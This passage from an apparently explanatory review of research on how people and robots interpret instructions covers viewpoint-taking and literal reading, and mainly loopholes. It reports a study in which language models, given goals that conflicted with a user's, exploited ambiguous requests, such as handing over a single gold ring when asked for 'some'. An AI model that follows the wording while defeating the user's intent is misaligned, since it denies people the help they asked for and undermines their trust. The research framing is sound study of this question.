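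The implications for a robot that receives instructions are less clear, because Loy and Demberg's participants were listening to a computer on a screen, and the studies they cite of people speaking to robots disagree. Some found that speakers take a robot's viewpoint more often than a person's, some found less often, and one found no difference. A robot that hears "the mug on the left" from across a table could treat the speaker's viewpoint as another unknown to infer, as RSA does with the question under discussion. If Loy and Demberg's result carries over, the robot's prior over viewpoints should depend on how capable it seems to people, and giving it a different voice could change whose left they mean.

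They collected their data in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT came out. A reputation for ability may not determine how literally people read a machine's messages now, since Mayn's participants rated ChatGPT's ability highly but still read its messages more literally than an adult's.

### Obeying the words and defeating the purpose

A parent tells a teenager playing loud music to put on headphones. The teenager puts them on but leaves the speakers blaring. Psychologists call this a loophole, meaning that the listener understands the request but deliberately acts on another reading that the words allow.

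A robot that takes instructions literally can appear to exploit a loophole without understanding the request. Someone who exploits a loophole on purpose has to infer what the speaker meant, as a pragmatic listener does, and then choose a different reading because it suits them better. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025) lists four requirements for this: representing one's own goals, inferring the other person's, noticing that they conflict, and noticing that the instruction is ambiguous. Better pragmatic inference therefore makes a machine more able to exploit loopholes, though whether it does so depends on its goals.

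Most of the evidence on how people judge loopholes concerns loopholes used by people, not robots. *Learning Loopholes* reports that children start using them at around five or six and expect to get into less trouble for a loophole than for refusing. Bridgers, Schulz and Ullman (2021), in *Loopholes, a Window into Value Alignment and the Learning of Meaning*, surveyed 260 parents about 425 children and found that loopholes were common and varied. *Loopholes*, a set of three studies, reports that others expect people to use loopholes when goals conflict and refusing has negative consequences, and that people use them most with equals and superiors. Robots are usually subordinate to the people who instruct them.

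In *Skirting the Sacred*, Parece, Bridgers and colleagues (2023) asked whether a loophole is still a lesser offence when the behaviour is morally wrong. Their 360 participants read short stories in which someone complied with a request, refused it or found a loophole. In a neutral story, a man whose housemate forbids bouncing balls in the kitchen bounces his ball in the living room. In a moral one, a friend tells a man to put back a package he has taken from a neighbour's porch, and he puts it back but takes a different one. Participants rated the consequences from 0 to 10.

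| Average difference in ratings | Neutral stories | Moral stories |
|---|---|---|
| Extra trouble for a loophole, compared with complying | 4.3 | 5.1 |
| Extra trouble for refusing, compared with a loophole | 1.1 | 0.25 |
| Extra amusement at a loophole, compared with refusing | 1.1 | 0.15 |

Neither of the two small differences in the moral stories was statistically significant, and Parece and colleagues conclude that a loophole in those stories is as bad as a refusal. Their second experiment suggests that this is slightly too strong. When 150 people chose whether a loophole or a refusal would cause more trouble, about 15% picked the loophole in neutral stories and 32% in moral ones (converted from the published estimates). Even in moral stories, most people picked the refusal.

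Even in the neutral stories, people judged a loophole to be much closer to refusing than to complying. If they judge robots in the same way, a robot that follows the words while defeating their purpose will get little credit for following them. But none of these experiments included a robot, and the experiments with AI tested what the machines do, not how people judge them. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, researchers gave models a goal that conflicted with the user's ambiguous instruction. For example, a model whose goal is to keep as many gold rings as possible could respond to a request for "some" of them by handing over one. The stronger models found and used such loopholes, and those that did so reasoned explicitly about the ambiguity and the conflict. Since the researchers supplied the conflicting goals, the results show that the models can exploit loopholes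 but give little evidence of how often they would in ordinary use.

In *Comparing the Evaluation and Production of Loophole Behavior*, Murthy, Bridgers and colleagues gave language models tasks developed for children and adults, asking the models to rate how much trouble a loophole would cause and to invent new loopholes. They caution that earlier AI behaviour looked like loophole use, but it is unclear whether the systems understood what people meant.

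People judging a robot would face the same uncertainty. Nobody believes that the teenager misunderstood, but a robot that puts headphones on its own head and leaves the music playing might well have misunderstood. The customers in Williams and colleagues' study rated the literal robot waiter fairly well, perhaps because they attributed its replies to poor comprehension. They might have rated it lower if they thought it had understood. Researchers could test this by replacing the listener in Parece and colleagues' stories with a robot and varying how capable it seems, as Loy and Demberg did with their computers.
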